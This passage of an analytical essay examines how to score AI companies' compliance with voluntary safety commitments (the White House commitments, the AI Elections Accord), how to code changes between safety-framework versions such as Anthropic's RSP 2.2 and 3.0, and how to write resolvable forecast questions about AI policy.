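| Anthropic is implementing controls to protect weights | Security practices for weights | Yes |
| Cohere took part in a public red-teaming challenge | External red-teaming | Yes |
| IBM had another company red-team its Granite models | External red-teaming | No, because IBM didn't explain how the exercise worked |

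The last two codes are hard to reconcile. IBM arranged outside testing of its own models and got no point, while Cohere got the point for joining an event that others organised. Google's point for limiting access to weights is also questionable. The recorded reason is that Google restricts access to necessary personnel, with no mention of weights, yet Cohere and Inflection were denied the same point because their restrictions didn't specifically cover weights. Outsiders can find such problems only because the researchers published a reason for every code.

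A stricter evidence rule can change a company's score even if its conduct stays the same. In an earlier version of the study, Salesforce got a yes for 19 internal red-teaming exercises and another for two external ones. Both became no in the final version because the researchers had found no evidence that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and too little information about the external ones. These two yes-or-no codes are worth 6.7 points of a company's total.

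For forecasts, it's better to have separate evidence rules for "kept" and "broken". A dated company document could be enough for "kept", while "broken" could require an admission by the company, a regulator's finding or a court judgment. Any other case would be coded "cannot be determined".

### Whether silence counts as failure

In the White House study, a score of 0 could mean that a company had published nothing relevant or that its documents fell short. But the companies had promised public disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting, which covers seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could have kept its promise without telling anyone. It may have had good reason to say nothing, since describing how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

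Apple shows how much this matters. It got 4 yes codes and 26 noes. For 14 of the noes, the recorded reason is only that the scorers found no relevant evidence. For the other 12 they found something and judged it insufficient, such as a bug bounty that didn't cover AI systems. Apple's score depends on how the 14 silences count:

| Rule for silence | Apple's score |
|---|---|
| Counts as no (the study's rule) | 4 of 30, or 13% |
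| Left out | 4 of 16, or 25% |
| Counts as yes | 18 of 30, or 60% |

If the other codes are right, the first and last rows are the lower and upper bounds on the share of commitments Apple kept. The public record is compatible with any share from 13% to 60%, so nobody should report 60% as Apple's score.

One indicator is whether a company has an insider threat detection program. Apple guards its product secrets closely and very probably has some way of catching employees who steal them, though it may not cover model weights. If it does, a forecaster who gave that a 70% chance would still score 0.49 under the study's rule, instead of the 0.09 they would get if the program were counted.

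Counting silence as a no prevents companies from raising their scores by publishing less. If a scorecard left silences out, a company that disclosed one good practice and nothing else would score 100%. The rule works well if a 0 is described as missing evidence ("Apple has not shown that it detects insider threats") rather than as a broken promise. A forecast question can use the same rule if it asks whether a company will publish evidence of a practice by a certain date.

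### Deadlines

The White House commitments have no deadline, whereas an election pledge has a natural one at the end of the government's term. The White House announced that the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", but most companies would have needed time to build a watermarking system. By the study's cut-off at the end of 2024, most of the companies had been signed up for more than 15 months, but Apple, which signed in July 2024, had only had about five months to act. Some of Apple's low score may therefore reflect its late start. Scoring every company 15 months after it signed would have been fairer, though it would have delayed Apple's result until October 2025.

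The codebook also has to say whether a company must have started, finished or continued the work to earn a point. Anthropic's point for security practices rests on controls that it "is implementing", so starting was enough. Apple and Meta got no credit for stated intentions. Microsoft ran a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about how AI might help solve global problems, but didn't get the point for helping citizens understand the technology, partly because the series was a one-time event. Each decision is defensible, but a forecaster couldn't have predicted any of them from the White House text alone.

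### Commitments that don't apply

Eight of the 16 companies had flagship models that produced no audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four points for watermarking. Amazon got one of its four points the same way because its flagship produced images and video but no audio. Palantir also got all three points for weight security because, to the researchers' knowledge, it wasn't a frontier model developer. In total, 36 of the 256 yes codes were for promises that didn't apply to the company.

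The watermarking average is 92.2% with these points and 26 out of 31, or 83.9%, without them. For weight security, the two possible treatments of Palantir's points, plus the study's own, give three results:

| Palantir's three codes | Yes codes | Average | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as yes | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 10 |
| Left out | 8 of 45 | 17.8% | 10 |
| Count as no | 8 of 48 | 16.7% | 11 |

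The 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, matches the last row, and the paper lists Palantir among the 11. That figure is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring in which Palantir got no points for weight security. The paper's text also gives Palantir an overall score of 36.7%, which is what it would have without those three points, while the score table gives 46.7%. A question that resolves on "the average score for weight security" therefore has two published answers.

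The rule also changes how the companies rank:

| Company | Inapplicable indicators | Count as yes (the study's rule) | Left out | Count as no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 80.0% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| Google | 0 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Palantir | 7 | 46.7% | 30.4% | 23.3% |
| Cohere | 4 | 43.3% | 34.6% | 30.0% |
| Adobe | 0 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
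| All 16 companies | 36 | 53.3% | 49.5% | 45.8% |

Palantir scores ten points higher than Adobe under the study's rule, but about six points lower if inapplicable indicators are left out. This reversal comes from the scoring rule, not from anything Palantir did. Leaving out those indicators also shrinks Anthropic's lead over Google from 3.3 points to 0.2.

Leaving inapplicable indicators out is usually the best rule, because counting them as yes or no raises or lowers a company's score for something it doesn't make. But someone still has to decide which indicators apply. Scale AI, best known for labelling training data, got three noes for weight security where Palantir got three yeses. If Scale AI's codes were also left out, the average would be 8 out of 42, or 19.0%.

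The White House text makes this decision harder because its scope changed. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. Under the July wording, a company that never built anything stronger than GPT-4 arguably had no model in scope, so most of the 30 indicators might not apply to it. Wang and colleagues avoided the question by scoring each company's flagship model, which was practical but replaced the text's scope with their own.

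### Contrary conduct

Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to combat child sexual abuse material, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited companies for helpful steps even when other conduct contradicted those steps, so that every company faced the same minimum standard.

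The alternative is to weigh the good against the bad, which requires much more judgment. Encryption protects children's private messages from criminals and strangers as well as from investigators, and it arguably helps Meta keep its promise to advance privacy, which appears in the same sentence of the White House text. Two scorers would probably disagree often. Taking the point away would lower Meta's score from 66.7% to 63.3% and end its tie with Amazon.

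The minimum standard is easier to apply, but together with the rule on evidence it makes a broken promise almost impossible to record, because one helpful step earns the point and the scorers use no outside evidence of harmful steps. A better scheme would use two indicators, "Did the company take a step towards the goal?" and "Did it do something that works against the goal?" Meta would get a yes on both, and readers could decide how to weigh them. A forecast question should use only one of these indicators.

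### Whether the company would have acted anyway

Some companies got points for things they were already doing. Meta got one for a climate research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and another for a free deep learning course, but the sources cited for both date from 2022, the year before it signed. If only actions begun after signing counted, Meta would lose both points and fall to 60%, or lower if other practices also turned out to be older. Anthropic got the child-protection point for reporting abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which US law already requires online service providers to do when they learn of such material.

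Whether to count practices that predate a commitment depends on the question. A company that promises to continue a good practice and does so has kept its promise. But if the question is whether the White House commitments changed anything, older practices shouldn't count. Wang and colleagues measured only whether companies kept their promises. They recommend that future commitments come with accountability measures, such as a transparency report after six months, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what companies did.

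Pledge research offers a partial solution, because it includes parties that never entered government. Some of their pledges come true anyway, for instance because the governing parties wanted the same thing. The share that do gives a rough estimate of how many promises would come true without the promiser in power. Researchers could similarly apply the 30 indicators to AI companies that didn't sign, such as xAI and Mistral. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies may be more likely to sign promises they already intend to keep, but it would show which indicators separate signatories from non-signatories. For example, all 16 signatories published information about their models' capabilities, but non-signatories probably do too, because it helps sell the models.

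### When signatories report in their own terms

Scorers of the White House commitments had to search for evidence because nobody had told the companies what to report. Some companies published accounts of their compliance but chose their own definitions. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting, but not under information sharing, which they took to mean sharing information beyond what is public.

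The AI Elections Accord shows the same problem on a larger scale. In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, made eight commitments to limit deceptive AI content in elections, one of which was to be transparent with the public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked the companies' reports a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

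The companies had three chances to report on their commitments. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, they could submit updates for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center asked them in December. About 85% gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three opportunities, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

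The reviewers rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or "failure to report/no progress". They used "not applicable" for cases like the chip designer Arm, which has no platform on which to police content. They accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so a rating of "met" means that a company gave a detailed enough account of meeting the commitment.

In the accord review, "partly met" also means something different from "partly fulfilled" in pledge research. A party that hires 3,000 of the 5,000 nurses it promised has partly fulfilled its pledge, and the extent is known. Many of the review's "partly met" ratings went to companies whose reports were vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, but described no specific action. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry initiative but no contribution to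 it. Either company may have done a great deal or almost nothing. Scoring "partly met" as a yes or a no would therefore treat missing detail as partial success or as failure.

The lowest rating covers both companies that said nothing about a commitment and companies that failed to keep it, as a 0 does in the White House study. The Brennan Center also gave each company a composite score, made up of its best rating on each commitment across the three reports. This favors companies that replied more than once. Suppose each report a company writes has an independent 40% chance of being detailed enough for a "met". Writing three reports raises its chance of getting at least one "met" to 78%, although its conduct is the same. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research all replied three times. The composite is a useful record of the best account each company gave of itself,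 but a poor basis for comparing what the companies did.

The review also separates compliance from effect. There was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of any major election, but this doesn't show that the companies kept their promises. They might have broken all eight without changing any result.

The Brennan Center recommends that future accords specify what companies must report and make them pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts. Forecasters could then predict whether the auditors will find that a company met a commitment. Under the accord as written, the best question they could have asked in early 2024 was whether a company would publish a progress report by a given date. The answer would have been easy to record, and it would have been no for more than half of the signatories listed on the accord's website.

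## Measuring change between versions of a text

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all revised their safety frameworks since the start of 2025, and forecasters may want to ask whether the next revision will be weaker. To resolve such a question, someone has to compare the two versions and record whether each clause became stronger or weaker.

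### Coding clauses in pairs

The team first saves every version with its number, effective date and download date. Anthropic published at least four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, so a forecast question has to specify a version.

Coders should next match each old clause with the new clause that governs the same action, wherever it now appears. Before they record a clause as removed, they should check the company's other current documents. In version 3.0 of its policy, for example, Anthropic says it will address some legal requirements in separate documents.

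Coders then give each pair one of five codes:

| Code | Test |
|---|---|
| Added | The new clause has no partner in the old version. |
| Removed | The old clause has no partner in any current document. |
| Strengthened | Some conduct that the old clause allowed would break the new one. |
| Weakened | Some conduct that would have broken the old clause doesn't break the new one. |
| Reworded without effect | The same conduct breaks both. |

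A revised clause can meet the criteria for both "strengthened" and "weakened". If "test every model once a year" becomes "test every large model once a month", coders should record two changes, because testing became more frequent but covers fewer models. Coders should also record whether each added or removed clause strengthens or weakens the policy, since a new clause that grants the company an exception makes the policy weaker.

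Coding each version separately and subtracting the results is much less accurate than coding the two versions together. Suppose coders who judge whether a clause is firm are right 90% of the time. If one coder reads the old version of an unchanged clause and another reads the new version, they will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A policy with 100 unchanged clauses would appear to have about 18 changes. A coder who sees both wordings together can notice that they are the same.

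The coders shouldn't know which version is newer, because someone who has read that AI companies are retreating from their promises will tend to find retreats. For each pair, an editor can randomly label the versions A and B, remove dates and phrases such as "this third iteration", and ask only which wording requires more. The editor can also include pairs that merely paraphrase each other, to learn how often coders report a change when there is none. Blinding won't work well for a famous revision like Anthropic's, but the editor can ask coders afterwards which version they thought was newer and check whether those who guessed correctly found more weakening.

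Software that compares web pages can't apply any of these tests. One automatic monitor reported changes to an OpenAI page when a "Loading" label appeared on it. Such software would register a switch from "will" to "may" as an equally small change, and a complete rewrite as a change to almost every line. Page comparison is useful for alerting the team to save a new copy.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

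Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. The safeguards are grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that crosses a capability threshold needs a higher level. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

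The summary of that version doesn't contain the word "pause", but most readers understood the policy as a promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

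Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains further commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

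Suppose Anthropic trains a model past a dangerous threshold before the matching safeguards exist, while competitors are racing ahead without any. This breaks the commitment on a strict reading of version 2.2 but not under version 3.0, so version 3.0 weakens the clause.

On a lenient reading, the old text (version 2.2) already let Anthropic keep up in a race. Stelling and colleagues, who scored that version, quote a provision under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors had no equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

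The code is still "weakened", because the default has changed. Version 2.2 released Anthropic from the duty only if it made a finding about its competitors, whereas version 3.0 applies the duty only if it makes a finding about them. Anthropic is therefore no longer bound when it can't tell what its competitors are doing. The two readings differ only on the size of the change.

The pause was not the only clause that changed:

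| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or deploying without adequate safeguards | Anthropic commits not to | A recommendation for the industry, binding on Anthropic only if others comply | Weakened |
| Models that help people with basic training make weapons | Covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covers chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Weakened (narrower scope) |
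| Security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Requires at least protection against theft by states | Recommends similar protection to the industry, while Anthropic plans ambitious security research | Weakened |
| Publishing information about risk | Anthropic will release key materials on testing and deployment | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Strengthened |
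| Public goals for safety work | None | Anthropic will maintain a roadmap of goals, which are "not hard commitments" | Added (stronger) |

A promise not to train a dangerous model matters more than a promise to publish goals, so it would be a mistake to subtract the two gains from the three losses and call the policy slightly weaker.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as making its decisions more transparent and accountable, which fits the stronger reporting clause.

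Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has replaced barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still thinks an open retreat is better than a silent breach or a quiet edit just before a launch. A commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong argues that the original text could have said so directly if the promise had always depended on other companies, and calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

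The critics have the stronger case about the old wording. The summary of version 2.2 has no condition about competitors, and Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a unilateral promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Coding the text can't settle whether the new policy is wiser.

Later versions have left this change in place, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made minor edits. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, later that month, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This counts as a strengthened clause.

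### Smaller edits at Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

Anthropic changed its central promise openly and at length. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks through many smaller edits while the study was under way:

| Framework | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | The safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
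| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI research that gives doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI may show outside experts unredacted documents |

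The first, fourth and fifth edits clearly weaken the text because they turn duties into permissions. The second makes it vaguer, but counts as "weakened" only on a lenient reading. A strict reader could still take a doubling of speed as the trigger, while a lenient reader could wait for a tripling. Google DeepMind also weakened the framework by adding a provision that lets it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with competitors' models.

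Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework dropped an earlier promise to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. A word-by-word search for softer verbs would miss this removal.

The examples from Stelling and colleagues show only the changes that lowered a company's score. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updated framework with newly covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use. A full comparison would record those additions as well as the losses. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a vaguer public text doesn't prove that a company has relaxed its internal rules. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, they add, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic published its reasoning, which makes its change easier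 to judge.

### When the scorers change their minds

Stelling and colleagues' own figures moved between two versions of their paper:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall score | 35% | 34% |
| Median score | 18.5% | 18% |
| Score for matching the best company on every criterion | 52% | 54% |
| OpenAI's governance score | 39% | 35% |
| G42's governance score | 42% | 38% |

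Google DeepMind's and xAI's revisions to their frameworks probably don't explain why their scores fell between the two versions of the paper. The paper lists nine criteria on which those revisions lowered a grade, but on at least seven of them the company's grade is the same in both versions. The earlier version had therefore probably already scored the revised frameworks. OpenAI and G42 also lost points, though the paper reports no revision of their frameworks.

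Most of the differences come from researchers regrading the same words. G42 promises independent internal audits to verify compliance with its policy. Researchers first scored that promise 50% on internal audit and later 25%, reasoning that checking compliance is different from checking whether the controls work. The second score is defensible, but G42 had done nothing to cause the drop.

The best-practice figure rose for a different reason. The earlier version put it at 30% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Meta's own score, probably because the team had used the best companies' overall results in that category instead of combining the best grade on each criterion. The later version puts it at 39%. Risk analysis counts for a quarter of the total, so this adds a little over two points, partly offset by lower grades elsewhere. The later version's text still gives Meta the old 30%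 for risk analysis, while its table gives 27%.

### The smallest detectable change

The two gradings make it possible to estimate how much a score can move when the text stays the same. The standard error of measurement, or SEM, is the typical size of the error in one score. A team can calculate it from repeated scores, or from the spread of scores and their reliability:

SEM = SD(differences) / √2

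SEM = SD(scores) × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, and reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between companies. The smallest detectable change, or SDC, is the smallest movement that would be unlikely to come from error alone:

SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM, or about 2.77 × SEM

The √2 is there because a change involves two scores, each with its own error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 1.96 sets a limit that error alone would exceed only about 5% of the time.

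For governance, the twelve companies' scores changed by between −4 and +1 points from the earlier grading to the later one. The standard deviation of the changes is 1.73, which gives a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 1.2 points and a smallest detectable change (SDC) of 3.4. A two-point rise in a company's governance score next year would be smaller than the SDC, so it wouldn't be enough to establish that the company's governance had improved.

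Even an SDC of 3.4 points is probably too low. The same team did both gradings and knew its first answers, so a new team would probably differ more. The second grading was also about one point stricter on average, a shift the formula leaves out because it counts only the scatter around the average. OpenAI's and G42's scores each fell by four points, more than the SDC, without a reported change in their frameworks.

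### The AI Safety Index

Reviewers for the index give each company one letter grade per domain, such as risk assessment or governance, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converts the grades to numbers, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six results.

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C:

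| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI overall | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | B | B− |
| Indicators | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 8 | 7 |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, which lowered its letter grade only because a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI had been just above that line. The institute printed a downward arrow beside OpenAI's previous grade but not beside Google DeepMind's, which had lost 0.07 points and remained a C.

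The panel also changed, with Robert Trager joining and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leaving. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, which makes 24 grades per company. OpenAI's fall would then equal two or three of those grades dropping one step, such as from B to B−. Replacing one of the four reviewers with someone who always graded one step lower would reduce every company's score by about 0.075 points, more than twice what OpenAI lost.

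The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are less likely to explain the fall, since both belong to the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade went up. But nobody can recalculate the grade without them, because each reviewer gives a single grade for the whole domain using private weights. A scorecard with fixed weights would allow this recalculation.

The change in risk assessment grades is the hardest to explain. In summer 2026 the institute placed OpenAI first in that domain and praised its broader set of tests, yet OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+. Anthropic's fell by the same amount. The reviewers may have expected more from companies with more dangerous models, the new panel may have been stricter, or the testing may have become worse in some respect. The published grades are consistent with all three explanations.

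To calculate an SDC for the index, readers would need its reliability, which the institute doesn't publish. They can still try some values. The nine companies' summer scores have a standard deviation of 0.85:

| Assumed reliability | SEM | SDC | Changes since winter that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.52 | DeepSeek (−0.55) |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.23 | DeepSeek, xAI (−0.52) and Z.ai (−0.24) |

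OpenAI's change of 0.03 would be detectable only if the reliability were above 0.9998, which is implausible for a panel of people exercising judgment. Meta's gain of 0.22, which the institute presents as an improvement from sixth place to fourth, wouldn't be detectable even if the reliability were 0.99. xAI's fall is large, but xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, so reviewers had less evidence.

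The institute could publish an SEM for each domain. It could also report the change among the six reviewers who served on both panels. Each reviewer's strictness would mostly cancel out of that change, since it affects both editions.

A domain grade can also move in the opposite direction from the clause people care about. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the first edition after the company dropped its unilateral pause clause, even though the institute urged the company to reverse that decision. The reviewers may have given more weight to the framework's detail and its commitments to outside audits.

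The panel's more specific finding, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Readers who distrust the panel for that reason can check this finding by comparing the old and new clauses themselves, which they can't do with a grade of 2.28.

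### Re-scoring old versions

When a team changes its codebook or its coders, it should score some of the old material again under the new arrangement. Suppose the summer panel had also graded the winter evidence on OpenAI and given it 2.20. The comparison would then have three scores:

| Evidence | Panel | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | Winter | 2.31 |
| Winter 2025 | Summer | 2.20 (hypothetical) |
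| Summer 2026 | Summer | 2.28 |

The first two scores differ only in who graded, so the new panel is 0.11 points stricter. The last two differ only in the evidence, so OpenAI improved by 0.08 points. The published figures compare the first score with the last, so they would have shown a 0.03-point decline even though OpenAI improved. These differences also contain error, so the team should re-score several companies and average the shift between panels.

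Hindsight can bias re-scoring. A coder who knows that Anthropic later dropped its pause commitment may rate the old promise as weaker than it seemed in 2025. Removing the dates and mixing old and new documents reduces this bias, for the same reason it helps with paired clauses. The team should also keep the original scores, because a change to the codebook shouldn't change how past forecasts resolved.

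Even perfectly consistent re-scoring can make an important change look small. One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria covers halting development until safeguards are ready. It counts for 3.25% of the total score, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy scored 50% on it. If version 3.0 scored zero on it and the same on everything else, Anthropic's overall score would fall by only 1.6 points, from 34% to about 32%. A few modest gains in reporting could cancel that out. Someone who wants to forecast whether Anthropic will restore its commitment to pause should therefore ask about the clause rather than the total score.

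## Writing and resolving the forecast question

Two careful people could answer the question "Will Anthropic restore its commitment to pause by the end of 2027?" differently, even though it is about a single clause. Suppose Anthropic's next policy promises to pause if two other leading developers also pause. One resolver would count this as a restored commitment, while another would object that the promise holds only if competitors cooperate.

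Decision analysts look for ambiguities like this with the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the future but can't read the question writer's mind. If she would have to ask what the writer meant before answering, the question needs rewriting. Here she would know every word of Anthropic's future policies and still have to ask whether a conditional promise counts.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still be hard to resolve, because resolvers can only use evidence they have access to. "Will Anthropic train a model without the safeguards its policy requires?" might pass once the writer defines the terms, but the evidence would be inside the company. The writer also has to tell resolvers where to look and what to do if they find nothing.

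### The parts of a question

A complete version of the question about Anthropic could have seven parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company not to train or deploy models past a capability threshold without the required safeguards. |
| Threshold | The verb is firm ("will", "must" or "commit"), and the duty applies by default, whatever other developers do. An exception that Anthropic has to invoke doesn't prevent a yes. |
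| Deadline | The policy is in effect at 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027. Resolvers may search until 31 January 2028. |
| Source | The policy on Anthropic's website |
| Fallback source | The last copy that the Internet Archive saved before the deadline |
| Pinned versions | Version 2.2 is an example of a yes and version 3.4 an example of a no. The question links to saved copies of both. |
| Annulment | Only if neither source is available. If Anthropic withdraws the policy, the answer is no. |

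Writers can test a draft question on documents whose answers they already know. For example, a threshold that required a commitment with no exceptions would have excluded version 2.2, because that version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had none. Version 2.2 contained the original promise, so restoring that promise word for word wouldn't have counted.

A question about whether a model will reach Critical under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can use the April 2025 definition or whichever one is in force at the deadline. The choice matters because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The April 2025 definition keeps the question's meaning fixed, but OpenAI may stop reporting against it and leave the resolver without a source. If the question uses the definition in force at the deadline,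 the resolver will still have a source, but OpenAI can change the answer by editing the text. For questions of a year or less, the April 2025 definition is usually the better choice, with a rule for what happens if OpenAI stops using it.

### How questions fail

The codes for vague company clauses also work on forecast questions. Missing sources may ruin as many questions as unclear wording does, though wording gets the most attention. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write and resolve 1,499 questions about late 2025. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them by hand and concluded that three needed to be annulled, all because data was unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one. For the other two, the sources the question allowed had never published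 the figure.

A source can also stay online but no longer show the information needed to resolve a question. One of the questions was whether the US transport department would list certain road safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A resolver who opened the page in January could see only what was on it then, so settling the question properly required archived copies. A safer wording would have asked what the page showed on one date, with an instruction to save a copy that day.

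Some questions are so broad that a routine event can resolve them yes. One example is "Will Congress pass a law that deals with AI this year?" Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the one for fiscal year 2026 had nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Many of them were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of the technology. A forecaster could therefore answer 99% without knowing anything about the politics of regulating AI companies.

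Other questions are nearly certain to resolve no. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution such as the EU announced an intention, questions about whether it would act within three months almost always resolved no. Forecasters who predict delay will therefore score well on AI policy questions drawn from press releases.

Resolving a question as no often means establishing that something didn't happen. This is easy for events that would be widely reported, such as a US attack on Greenland. It's much harder for obscure ones, such as the EU and Italy publishing a tender to extend an undersea cable to East Africa. Many AI policy questions are about obscure events, such as a regulator opening an inquiry into one company. The question writer should name a register or page where the event would have to appear, and state that the answer is no if it isn't there by the search date.

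### Two markets on a US AI law

In mid-2026 two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, ran markets on whether the United States would pass an AI law by the end of the year. Traders on these exchanges buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 17 cents corresponds roughly to a 17% chance. On 3 June, Kalshi's price was 17%, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, and Polymarket's was 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. ClearMarket, which tracks both exchanges, also copied their rules:

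| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Products that use large language models | AI systems |
| Bans | On creating them | On creating or releasing specific systems |
| Limits on training | Count | Count |
| Limits on certain uses | Count | Count |
| Foreign trade | Limits on Americans' use of foreign products, or on selling US ones abroad, count | Not listed |
| Human oversight | Not listed | A requirement for human oversight or involvement counts |
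| Legal step | A bill "becomes law" by 1 January 2027 | A bill is "signed into federal law" by 31 December 2026 |
| Source | Library of Congress | Official US government sources, or a consensus of credible reporting |
| Who decides | Kalshi's staff | UMA, a system that can end in a vote by holders of a digital token |

ClearMarket grades Kalshi's rules A for clarity and Polymarket's B, but neither text passes the clairvoyance test. If Congress overrode a veto, the bill would become law without the president's signature, so a literal reader would resolve Kalshi's market yes and Polymarket's no. Kalshi's rules don't include the word "federal", and only the choice of the Library of Congress as the source implies that a state law wouldn't count. The rules also allow for "an introduced bill" that brings AI software under existing export bans. A clairvoyant would have to ask whether Congress must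 also pass that bill, though Kalshi almost certainly meant that it must.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* covered the same event for 2025 with fuller criteria. A law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology rules. Binding requirements could be mandatory standards for safety or transparency, prohibited uses, or compliance mechanisms with enforcement. A veto override counted, while executive orders, research funding and mere definitions of AI didn't. Applying all three sets of rules to the same five bills gives quite different answers:

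| A federal bill that would… | Kalshi | Polymarket | RAND Forecasting Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as SB 53 does | Probably no | Probably no | Yes |
| ban the sale of US language models to China | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| require a human operator in every driverless truck | Probably no | Yes | Only if the bill names AI |
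| bar the Defense Department from using the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI | Arguably yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| require human judgment over military AI and ban AI surveillance of people in the US | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |

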